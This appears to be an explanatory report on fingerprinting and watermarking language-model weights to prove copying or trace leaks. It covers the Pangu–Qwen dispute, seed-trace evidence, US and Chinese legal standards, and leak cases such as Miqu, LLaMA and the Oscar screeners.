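On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. A few days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and then training it further.

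Yoon and colleagues compared models by the standard deviations of their attention weights rather than by individual weights. Each attention layer has four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, and they computed one standard deviation per table. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. They rescaled each curve to remove differences in overall size, stretched the shorter curves if the models had different numbers of layers, and computed the correlation between corresponding curves.

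For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely for models with a documented common origin, including one that Alibaba had upcycled itself. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the accusers also cited a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

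Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It also said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, as Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025) reports. That could explain the copyright line, since a developer can reuse Alibaba's code without using its weights.

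The statistic is too weak to establish whether one model was copied from another. It reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number, so the comparison rests on four curves with a few dozen points each. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the points are even less informative than their number suggests. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between other models also show that the curves can be quite similar without any copying. Within the Qwen family, correlations range from 0.4 to 0.9, and a score of 0.927 is only slightly above that range. In HuRef's tests, by contrast, independent models scored at most 0.03.

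The argument is also partly circular. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their natural fingerprint survives even the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reports for Pangu, but their only example is Pangu itself, so they are assuming that Huawei copied the model. The correlation is a good reason to investigate further. Since the weights of both models are public, anyone could compare them with REEF, which works for models of different shapes. Even a low score would not fully clear Huawei, because REEF was tested on at most 700 billion tokens of further training.

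### Family resemblance and descent

In August 2026, the network company Cisco and the start-up VAIL published *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of models whose ancestry is documented. The researchers looked at Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. Cisco's method compares weights, and VAIL's compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the nearest neighbours in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

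| Documented origin of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, but the results are averages and don't identify the parent of any single model. In the middle row, Nvidia's own models are no closer than average to Qwen in their weights but are closer in their behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models may explain this, though they can't rule out differences between the catalogues. Nvidia has used Qwen models to produce training data, so behaviour may show whose outputs a model learned from as well as whose weights it inherited.

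Chang and colleagues also warn that similarity does not show which of two models came first. The dated commitments described earlier can help establish the order, and for openly released models the release dates may be enough.

### Traces of the starting values

Will DePue, in Unemployment Labs' November 2026 study *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used published weights to recover traces of the random values from which training had started. The probability of these traces arising by chance can be calculated much more clearly. The widely used software PyTorch arranges the starting values differently depending on how many processor cores the chip has, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*. Nvidia's Hopper chips use 132 cores, and its newer Blackwell chips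 use 148 or 152.

DePue tried about six trillion combinations of layout and seed, the number that starts the random generator. With that many combinations, the best accidental match should be about eight standard errors above chance. For six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, the strongest matches with Blackwell layouts were between 49 and 1,385 standard errors above chance. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. According to Antipov, DePue used a real Blackwell chip to reproduce 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values almost exactly.

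The study was about export controls. It shows which chips produced the starting values, but not where those chips were or whether they also did the training. The same traces can also reveal that one model descends from another. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro and Kimi K3 have the same seed, and DePue suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. The seed works much like the key to a weight mark, although the developer didn't intend it as one. The false-positive rate is easy to calculate because the starting values are random in a known way.

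However, a shared seed does not prove copying. Programmers often choose simple seeds such as 42, and two companies that use the same seed, software and layout could independently start their models from the same values. A long, random seed would be stronger evidence.

### Identical files

None of these methods can distinguish between recipients of the same file. HuRef and REEF give the same score whichever recipient leaked it, so to identify the leaker, the owner needs a recipient-specific mark or outside records such as access logs and messages.

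The owner can sometimes trace a leak through a recipient's own changes to the model. If one recipient fine-tuned its copy before the leak, the leaked weights may be closer to that recipient's version than to the original. The owner needs the recipient's version to check this, and a match would not establish whether the recipient leaked the file or someone stole it.

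## What a court would need besides the mark

A mark can connect a leaked model to its owner and to one recipient's copy. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also show that the defendant broke a law or contract and, in most cases, provide evidence of what the defendant knew. Courts have little experience with such marks. *Who Owns The Machine's Mind* (Dave, 2025) describes courts as only beginning to consider whether a model's behaviour can count as proof. The closest precedents concern ordinary software.

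In a US federal court, the owner first tests the suspect model from outside (a black-box test) and files a complaint. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the complaint survives, discovery begins. Each side must then hand over relevant evidence, and the owner can demand the suspect model's weights. An expert looks for the mark in those weights (a white-box reading). The judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert, and the jury decides whether the owner's account is more likely true than not. A black-box match is therefore most useful for getting a case started, while a white-box reading is most useful for winning it.

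### Four possible claims

| Claim | What the owner or prosecutor must show | What a mark contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a licence or confidentiality agreement | The recipient accepted certain terms and broke them | Whose copy leaked |
| Civil trade-secret claim | The model was secret, the owner protected it, and the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it | That the suspect model is a copy, and whose |
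| Criminal trade-secret theft | A particular person knowingly stole the secret, beyond reasonable doubt | A lead for investigators |
| Copyright infringement | Copyright protects the weights, and the defendant copied them | That the suspect model is a copy |

A contract claim is the simplest option if the leak came from a recipient who signed an agreement, because the owner doesn't have to prove that the model was a trade secret. The owner generally can't bring a contract claim against people who never signed one.

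Trade-secret law does apply to outsiders. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers technical and business information in any form if its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and the information has value because others don't know it. In an article published alongside Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler writes that the weights of leading models comfortably meet this definition. Openly released weights aren't secret, so their developer has to rely on the licence or copyright.

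IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) notes that protective measures need not be "heroic" or "fail-safe", but that a defendant can always point to something the owner failed to do. A recipient mark helps a little, since it shows that the owner kept track of every copy. But it doesn't keep anything secret, and it can't make up for missing access controls or for sending the model to partners who never agreed to keep it confidential.

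The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who obtained it improperly or broke a duty of confidence. Tishler gives the example of a start-up that builds a product on an openly posted model without knowing that the model's makers had distilled it from someone else's. The same question arises if the start-up downloads leaked weights. A hidden mark cannot warn the start-up, because only the owner can read it. A public notice identifying the leaked file could warn it, but the longer the file circulates, the harder it is to argue that its contents are still secret.

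The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar definition and also requires reasonable steps to protect the secret. It lists unauthorised copying of electronic files as one unlawful way to acquire a secret. An owner who can prove that a particular person copied the weights without permission may therefore have a claim even if that person never ran the model. US law also treats wrongful acquisition as a separate violation.

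To convict someone under section 1832 of the US criminal code, prosecutors must show that the thief knew the theft would injure the owner and benefit someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Section 1831 covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign power. A mark does not show the knowledge or intent that these sections require.

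Copyright is the least certain of the four. It protects expression but not function, and Dave argues that weights are functional. A developer could reply that people chose the model's design and training data, but an automatic process then set the weights. Even a mark that proves copying very well is useless if the law doesn't protect what the defendant copied. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that the relative lack of other protections is one reason AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits.

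### Does a hidden mark count as a copyright notice?

US copyright law protects labels as well as works. 17 U.S.C. § 1202 forbids removing or falsifying "copyright management information" in order to help or hide an infringement. Such information includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. A television channel's logo is a plausible example. Truskowski (2022) gives the statutory damages as $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

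A plain line of text in the model file that names the developer would fit the definition well. A hidden mark fits less well, because the U.S. Code covers information "conveyed in connection with copies" of a work, and a mark that only its owner can read hardly conveys anything to others. The owner could answer that the definition includes digital information and identifying numbers, and doesn't require them to be visible. That argument is much weaker for a mark without a payload, or for a trigger mark that makes the model output "hedgehog", than for a payload that stands for the owner's name.

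Recipient marks face a further obstacle because the U.S. Code's definition of copyright management information excludes personally identifying information about a user of the work. A number that identifies an individual researcher probably falls under this exclusion, but one that identifies a company's licence might not, because it refers to terms of use rather than a person.

Even if a mark qualifies, the owner must show that the defendant removed it intentionally and at least had reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement. Someone who destroys a secret mark by ordinary fine-tuning did not intend to remove it. And if copyright doesn't protect the weights, there is no infringement to help or hide. The provision is therefore a reason to add a visible notice, but a poor basis for a claim about a hidden mark.

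### Why use is hard to prove

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI for obtaining its trade secrets through employees it had hired or tried to hire. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again, as Tishler (2026), in *xAI v OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted*, reports. One engineer had allegedly copied xAI's source code about a month before starting at OpenAI. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), Lin held that this wasn't enough to infer that he used the code in his new job.

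xAI's second attempt centred on another engineer, Xuechen Li, who gave a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. The first page of his slides bore the words "confidential material". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, dated 15 June 2026, Lin found an innocent explanation for each step in xAI's argument. Li might have used the slides as notes and never shown the label. The interviewers might have thought it referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Or they might have taken the material to be sensitive but not a trade secret. xAI had alleged no facts to exclude these explanations.

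Lin also held that passively receiving a secret does not count as acquiring it, and that xAI should have investigated its claims before suing. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of its legal fees. An owner who sues with only a few matching triggers as evidence also risks being asked to pay the defendant's legal fees.

The order contrasts Li's slides with a report in an earlier case whose cover named the company Genentech and was marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only". Readers can see from a label like that whose secret it is, but not from a hidden mark. An owner who wants to prove the recipient knew this should therefore also put a visible notice in the file and have the recipient sign for it. A thief can delete the notice, but a recipient who signed for the file can hardly deny having seen the notice.

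A model mark would not have helped xAI, because its complaint was about source code and training methods, which carry no mark into a competitor's model. It would be more useful to a company whose marked weights were stolen. If a rival's public chatbot gives the planted answers, the rival is probably running the stolen model or a descendant of it, which is evidence of use. The same mark in an unused file on the rival's server would show only possession, which Lin held is not misappropriation by itself.

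### Copied bugs and planted answers

In an article for Beck Reed Riden after the February dismissal, Tishler asks how xAI could ever have shown that a stolen file shaped a finished model. Tishler thinks the question may be impossible to answer without deep access to the defendant's systems, and recommends looking for traces visible from outside.

The closest precedent for trigger marks is *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a 2015 case about design software. Autodesk alleged that its competitor's products had the same oddities and bugs as its own, and that these could only have come from large-scale copying of its code. The judge let the trade-secret claims proceed but did not decide whether ZWCAD had copied anything. Like a planted answer, a bug serves no purpose, so an independent developer would have no reason to reproduce it.

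One advantage of planted answers over bugs is that an expert can calculate how often an unrelated model would match them, if the owner drew them at random. Nobody can calculate how often two programmers will make the same mistake. But the owner chose the planted answers in private, so they are persuasive only with a dated commitment.

In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the evidence was circumstantial. A former executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after he left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The new company had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, the only position in which WeRide's code would have been useful. The court found this enough to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. Speed is weaker evidence in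 cases about AI models, as Tishler points out, because AI companies release new capabilities all the time.

A defendant confronted with matching triggers could claim that it never had the weights and instead distilled its own model from the owner's public service. Whether distillation breaks trade-secret law is unsettled. The statute permits reverse engineering, but Tishler notes that an appeals court in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) found that using a bot to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website could be improper. Most trigger marks don't survive distillation, so a match on one of them makes the defendant's claim implausible. A match on a mark built to survive distillation, like DeepTracer's, is consistent with either theft or distillation, so an owner who wants to prove that someone stole the weights is better off with a mark that distillation destroys.

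### Reading the mark in the weights

Discovery can settle whether the defendant copied the model's weights or distilled the model, because a weight mark doesn't survive distillation. If an expert finds the mark in the suspect model, distillation can't explain it. A weight mark can also have a far lower false-positive rate than a handful of matching triggers.

The owner has to make sure that the defendant hands over the right model. Before suing, the owner should send the suspect service a few hundred ordinary questions and record the questions, answers and dates. The expert can later put the same questions to the model weights that the defendant produces in discovery. If the two sets of answers clearly differ, the defendant must explain why. The defendant may have replaced the model for legitimate reasons, so the owner should also ask for old versions and training records.

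The evidence could also disappear. Tishler concludes from WeRide that defendants have the strongest motive to destroy the records that would reveal copying, and advises owners to send a formal demand to preserve them no later than the day they sue. Under section 1836 of the U.S. Code, a court can also order the seizure of property in extraordinary circumstances, before the defendant knows about the case. Seizing a file from a rented data centre abroad would probably be harder than seizing one from a laptop.

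An expert with both sets of weights can also compare them directly. A court in China relied on such a comparison in 2025, in a case where no mark had been planted.

### The Beijing ruling

On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a comic character. Seven weeks later, the company Yiruike added a very similar effect to its B612 app. Douyin had trained its model on drawings it commissioned from artists, and it accused Yiruike of copying the model's structure and parameters, which include the weights.

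The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on 31 March 2025, upholding an earlier judgment. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that the two models were nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which slide filters across an image. According to a summary by China's Supreme People's Court, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the judges considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the models were and whether Yiruike had evidence of developing its own. They found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly. Yiruike did not offer sufficient evidence to the contrary and had to bear the consequences.

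The ruling rests on unfair-competition law, not copyright. Douyin had invested in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, which the court treated as legally protected. The Supreme People's Court included the case in a list meant to help other courts decide similar cases consistently.

The evidence was a natural fingerprint. A planted mark would have added little, because Yiruike was a competitor with a public product and the court didn't have to work out which of several recipients had leaked a file. A US court might not have put the same pressure on the defendant to prove independent development.

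### Rules for expert evidence

An American jury would hear about a mark from an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls the expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several factors to consider. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, list five:

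| Factor | How a weight mark with a committed random key would do |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, on marked and unmarked models |
| Have other researchers reviewed it? | Yes for several published methods, but not necessarily for the owner's own version |
| Is the error rate known? | The false-positive rate is calculable, but the miss rate depends on what the thief did to the model |
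| Do standards control its use? | Barely, since MPAI's specification does not measure false positives |
| Do experts generally accept it? | In research, but not yet in forensic practice |

Judges can weigh the factors differently from case to case, so a weakness in one does not automatically exclude the evidence. The unknown miss rate matters mainly if a defendant relies on a negative test to show that a model is not a copy. A positive result is persuasive even if the test often misses altered copies. The owner may have more trouble showing that the expert applied the method properly. It would help if the expert tested the exact software on control models, with and without marks, before opening the suspect's file.

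The federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. It would extend the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Comments closed in February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would make little difference to an owner who calls an expert. An owner who gave the jury a detector's printout without calling one would still have to meet Rule 702's requirements.

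### What a study of text watermarks implies for model marks

In a July 2026 study, Tamim and Khan applied the *Daubert* factors to three text watermarks. KGW, like the watermark Gloaguen and colleagues trained into a model, makes certain "green" tokens more likely. Unigram uses the same green tokens throughout. The third was an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. For each method, Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens, had a small language model paraphrase them, and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning.

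| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts the detector missed | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases that lost a previously detected mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unmarked texts with a false positive | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Score for forensic readiness, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that none of the three satisfied more than two of the five factors. This is reasonable for these settings, but the texts were very short. If half the vocabulary is green, 80 per cent of the tokens in a 50-token text must be green to pass the threshold they used for KGW and Unigram, compared with 59 per cent in a 500-token text. The paraphrasing results also come from fewer texts than the table suggests, because the 100 KGW paraphrases are versions of only nine originals.

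The high miss rates have little bearing on weight marks, which an expert can read from thousands or millions of weights. Paraphrasing a model's answers doesn't change its weights. Both findings matter more for marks that the owner reads from generated text, such as GaussMark, although an owner who can query a service can collect far more than 50 tokens.

Tamim and Khan point out that a detected watermark may be a forgery or a leftover from distillation, and the same doubts arise with some model marks. They also found that moving SynthID's threshold by 10 per cent changed 93.6 per cent of its verdicts. An owner's expert should likewise check whether a small change in the threshold would change the verdict. With 100 random-label triggers, raising the threshold from 30 matches to 33 would not affect the verdict on a copy that still gives 90 of the planted answers, but it would clear one that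 gives 31.

Tamim and Khan's scoring system shows the risk of relying on a checklist. Unigram reached the 40 points needed to be rated "conditionally forensic ready", although its detector missed more marked texts than either of the other two. Tamim and Khan acknowledge this as a limit of scoring by points.

### A tiny false-positive rate is not the probability of innocence

Suppose a test finds a mark in one unmarked model in a million, and it finds one in the defendant's. The chance that the defendant is innocent depends on both this false-positive rate and how likely copying was before the test, so it is not necessarily one in a million. The false-positive rate is the probability of a match if the model is unrelated, whereas the court needs the probability that the model is unrelated, given a match. Lawyers and statisticians call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

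If *p* is the probability of copying before the test, *d* the chance that the test recognises a real copy and *f* the false-positive rate, then

*P*(copy, given a match) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table uses *d* = 0.95. In the middle column, other evidence already made copying as likely as not. In the last column, the owner had no particular suspect and scanned two million public models, one of which was a copy.

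| False-positive rate | One suspect, *p* = 0.5 | Scan of two million models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 32% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.9999% | 99.8% |

With a false-match rate of one in a million, the scan produces about two false matches along with the real one, so a match is more likely to be wrong than right. The owner can fix this by using a stricter threshold or by checking each match with a second, independent mark. The owner must also tell the court how it found the defendant.

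Human error limits what a stricter threshold can achieve. If the owner's staff enter the wrong recipient in the register once in 1,000 deliveries, the chance of naming the wrong recipient is about one in 1,000, even if the mark itself would give a false result only once in a billion readings. A court should ask how the register was kept as well as how reliable the mark is. Signed receipts make mistakes in the register easier to catch.

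### From the copy to the person

Suppose the mark shows with certainty that the leaked file is the copy issued to a company where 25 employees had access to the model. The other evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance that one of them leaked it, a 40 per cent chance that an intruder stole it and a 10 per cent chance that it came from the owner's own archive. Expert testimony about the mark doesn't change those chances, because the mark fits all three explanations equally well. If the 25 employees are equally likely to have leaked the file, each has only a 2 per cent chance of being the leaker, even if the mark's false-positive rate is one in a billion.

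Further evidence can change that. Suppose the access logs show that one employee downloaded the whole model the night before the leak, and that such a download is 20 times as likely if this employee is the leaker as if someone else is. The odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, which is a probability of 29 per cent. That is not enough even for a civil claim, since the employee may have had a good reason for the download or an intruder may have used the account. If investigators also trace the upload to the employee's home, and that is 500 times as likely if the employee is the leaker, the probability rises to 99.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but they show that the case against a person has to rest on evidence besides the mark, such as access logs and upload records.

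Apple's July 2026 complaint against OpenAI and two former Apple employees contains allegations of this kind. According to Tishler, Apple says one of the employees kept a company laptop, used a flaw in the login system to reach Apple's files after leaving, downloaded dozens of them and joked about it in a message to a former colleague. The allegations are unproven, but they concern a named person's actions and knowledge. Apple also sued both former employees for breach of contract.

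If a contract makes a recipient pay for any leak of its copy, whoever caused it, the owner doesn't have to identify the leaker. The owner only has to prove that the leaked file was that recipient's copy, and a recipient mark is well suited to proving that. The clause would also cover a recipient who lends the copy to someone else, as an actor did with his Oscar screeners. A careful recipient might accept the clause only with a limit on the amount and an exception for leaks from the owner's archive. The owner would then have to show that its own copy had stayed secure.

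## Where marks have been used, and whether they deter

Developers seldom say whether they mark their models. In January 2024, Mistral said that it did, after a customer's employee leaked one of its models. Of the known language model leaks, this one is the closest to the situation that recipient marks are meant for, but much about it is still unclear.

### The Miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Users soon suspected that the model was Mistral's, because the upload page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's own models. One scientist asked whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some thought Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since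 it tended to release models without notice, and others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed the leak by 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

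Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch left a note on the upload page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the company seemed to have no plans to get the model removed. In the discussion under his note, *Might consider attribution*, most users joked or celebrated, but one objected angrily that the model was stolen.

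Another user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Someone replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized. In any case, quantizing rounds the weights, which does little harm to a faint pattern in them.

Mensch did not say what kind of watermark it was, whether each customer's copy had a different one, or whether Mistral used it to find the employee. If every copy carried the same mark, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. With so few customers, Mistral might have found the source by asking them, or the employee might have confessed. The Miqu leak is therefore not evidence that a watermark has traced a leaked model to its source.

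None of these reports mentions legal action either. A trade-secret claim would have been hard to make, because it requires reasonable measures to keep the model secret, and Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". A breach-of-contract claim would have depended on what the customer had signed.

### LLaMA and a forgotten download link

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Within days, a 4chan user posted the model as a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other instead of from a central server.

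Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier that Meta used to track down leakers. According to shawwn (2023), a developer who examined the files, this was just the personal download link that Meta had sent, which the leaker had included by accident and which still worked. Meta presumably had a list of these links, so shawwn expected it could look up the recipient.

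The first-hand account is more convincing because shawwn used the link to download the model from Meta's servers. If that account is right, the leaker could have removed the evidence by deleting one small file, whereas a mark in the weights would have stayed in every copy. Meta did not name a leaker in its statement to Vice, saying only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

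Meta shut off the link within two hours after shawwn told others about it. Ninety minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on another company's servers. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about shawwn's download script, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub. In June, two US senators asked Meta what it had done to track the model's distribution. They wrote that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

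A mark in the weights could not have undone the LLaMA leak, because it does not stop a copy from running or reveal where the copy is. But it can help with takedown requests, because the owner can use it to show that an uploaded model is theirs even after retraining. This works only with websites that respond to such requests, not with torrents.

### The Oscar screeners

In one film industry case, hidden marks linked leaked copies to a person. For the 2004 Academy Awards, screeners carried a new hidden mark that identified each tape and, through the mailing records, its recipient. Seven nominated films then appeared on the internet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004), the marks in all seven identified the recipient as Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member, who admitted sending his copies to Russell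 Sprague, a man in Illinois.

The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) reports that Caridi had been doing this for at least three years, with about 60 films a year. FBI agents searched Sprague's home and found copying equipment and hundreds of screeners. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement, and the Academy expelled Caridi.

Warner Bros. also sued Caridi over two of the films. The judge called his conduct "particularly egregious" and awarded the maximum of $150,000 per film, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004). Caridi had signed an agreement with the Academy on how he could use the screeners, which made it hard for him to claim an innocent mistake. With the damages and legal fees due to Columbia Pictures, he owed more than $600,000, according to Rotten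 Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004).

The evidence was unusually good because the marks in seven films identified the same person. One mark might be misread, but seven misreadings that all led to the same person would be extremely unlikely. Caridi's admission and the search of Sprague's home then confirmed the identification. However, the case did not test whether a mark would hold up against a hostile expert, because Warner Bros. won by default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not contest the claim (Soocher, 2004, *Bit Parts*).

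Other marks have traced leaks to an office or a company without identifying the person responsible. TechCentral reports that in 2015, marks on a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* led the FBI to a film executive's office, but it does not establish who copied the film there. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports another case, in which a talent agency put its screeners on a server for clients. Warner Bros. said that friends and family also gained access. Several marked films leaked, and the agency settled the studio's lawsuit. The studio could hold the agency responsible without proving which person with access had passed the films on.

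The Academy now shows films to its members on a streaming platform that gives each viewer's stream its own mark, according to Akamai, one of the suppliers. Marks were less common on discs. MESA reported an undated count in which 17 of 48 screeners had come by ordinary post, which suggested they were unmarked. A marked disc cost more than $20 to make and send, compared with less than $2 for an unmarked one. Model developers have less reason to skip marking because of expense, since Brown and colleagues' method computes a mark in a tenth of a second.

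### Did screener leaks become rarer?

Leaks from Oscar screeners fell, but slowly, and marks are only one of several possible reasons. The best figures come from Andy Baio, who has tracked leaks of Oscar-nominated films for years. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* reports that 89 per cent of nominated films leaked from screeners in 2003 and 2004, compared with 33 per cent in 2015. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* reports that the share fell below 10 per cent in 2021. Some of Baio's counts stop on nomination day and others run until the ceremony, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

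TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low* puts the highest number of leaks, 29 films, in 2007. The number had fallen to seven by 2019. If the judgment against Caridi had frightened other Academy members, leaks should have dropped soon after 2004. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* quotes Baio as saying in 2011 that marks and prosecutions had "almost certainly contributed to the decline". They may have, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other changes.

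The main rival explanation is that pirates stopped needing screeners. Films now reach streaming services and shops much sooner, and a pirate has no reason to publish a screener once a better copy is available. In 2021, high-quality copies of every nominated film were online before the ceremony. Marks may have reduced leaks from screeners, but they did not keep the films off the internet. One pirate group blamed stronger copy protection on the discs, and another said it had lost its contacts.

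Arrests may have had a clearer effect. The group EVO released more screeners than anyone else in 2020 and 2021. Then police in Portugal arrested its suspected leader, and screener leaks stopped, according to TorrentFreak's *Are Pirated Movie Screeners Off Limits Since the EVO Bust?*. Fear of arrest could explain this, but so could the loss of the main supplier. The police acted on intelligence from an industry alliance, and the article does not mention marks.

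A film comes out within months, and then anyone can copy it, but the developer of an unreleased AI model may keep the weights secret for as long as the model is useful. A leaked copy may then be the only one outsiders can get, so preventing a single leak is worth more for a model than for a film screener.

### Who marks models today

The Dutch chipmaker NXP offers a tool for marking small models that run inside devices. The developer makes a secret drawing and combines it with ordinary pictures, such as cat photographs. The tool gives these trigger pictures a wrong label, such as "dog", and adds them to the training data. An independently trained model should still label them "cat". *To Protect Machine Learning IP, Model Watermarking Is on the Rise* (Hertz, 2023) described the tool as new in February 2023.

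NXP compares the triggers to Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer whom the editors of a 1975 encyclopedia invented to catch copyists. NXP argues that the drawing also strengthens a copyright claim, because the drawing is a creative work and the training data may not be. This argument is optimistic, because a court would have to accept that a model trained on the drawing contains a copy of it. NXP also advises developers to record when they chose and inserted the mark. This is more useful, although a date from an outside service would be more convincing than the developer's own records. The tool is meant to prove ownership, not to tell customers' copies apart.

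MPAI published test results for three methods in its May 2026 specification: the weight mark of Uchida and colleagues, the trigger mark of Adi and colleagues, and No-Constraint Traceability, which replaces the values of secretly chosen weights. The tests cover five image models and several changes that a user or thief might make, including added noise, fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and a second mark.

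The trigger mark lengthened training by 63 per cent and the weight mark by 17 per cent. At their standard settings, both marks changed the error of the two image classifiers by 2 to 7 per cent of its original value. Replacing weights took no extra training, but replacing about 16,000 of them late in training nearly tripled the error of the smaller classifier, ResNet8.

All three marks survived fine-tuning. Setting half of ResNet8's weights to zero left only 30 per cent of the triggers working, below MPAI's threshold of 40 per cent, but it also raised the model's error by 161 per cent. MPAI concludes that the owner can read each mark until the model gets worse. The tests are useful for comparing methods, but they include no language models, no collusion and no attempt to rewrite the weights without changing the answers. The specification also leaves out cryptographic protection, such as dated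 commitments.

No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that it marks the weights of its main models. Brown and colleagues recommend marks as a cheap and effective response to theft, but they are outside researchers. Some laboratories may mark their models without saying so, which would help them investigate a leak but would not discourage anyone from leaking.

### The chance of a penalty

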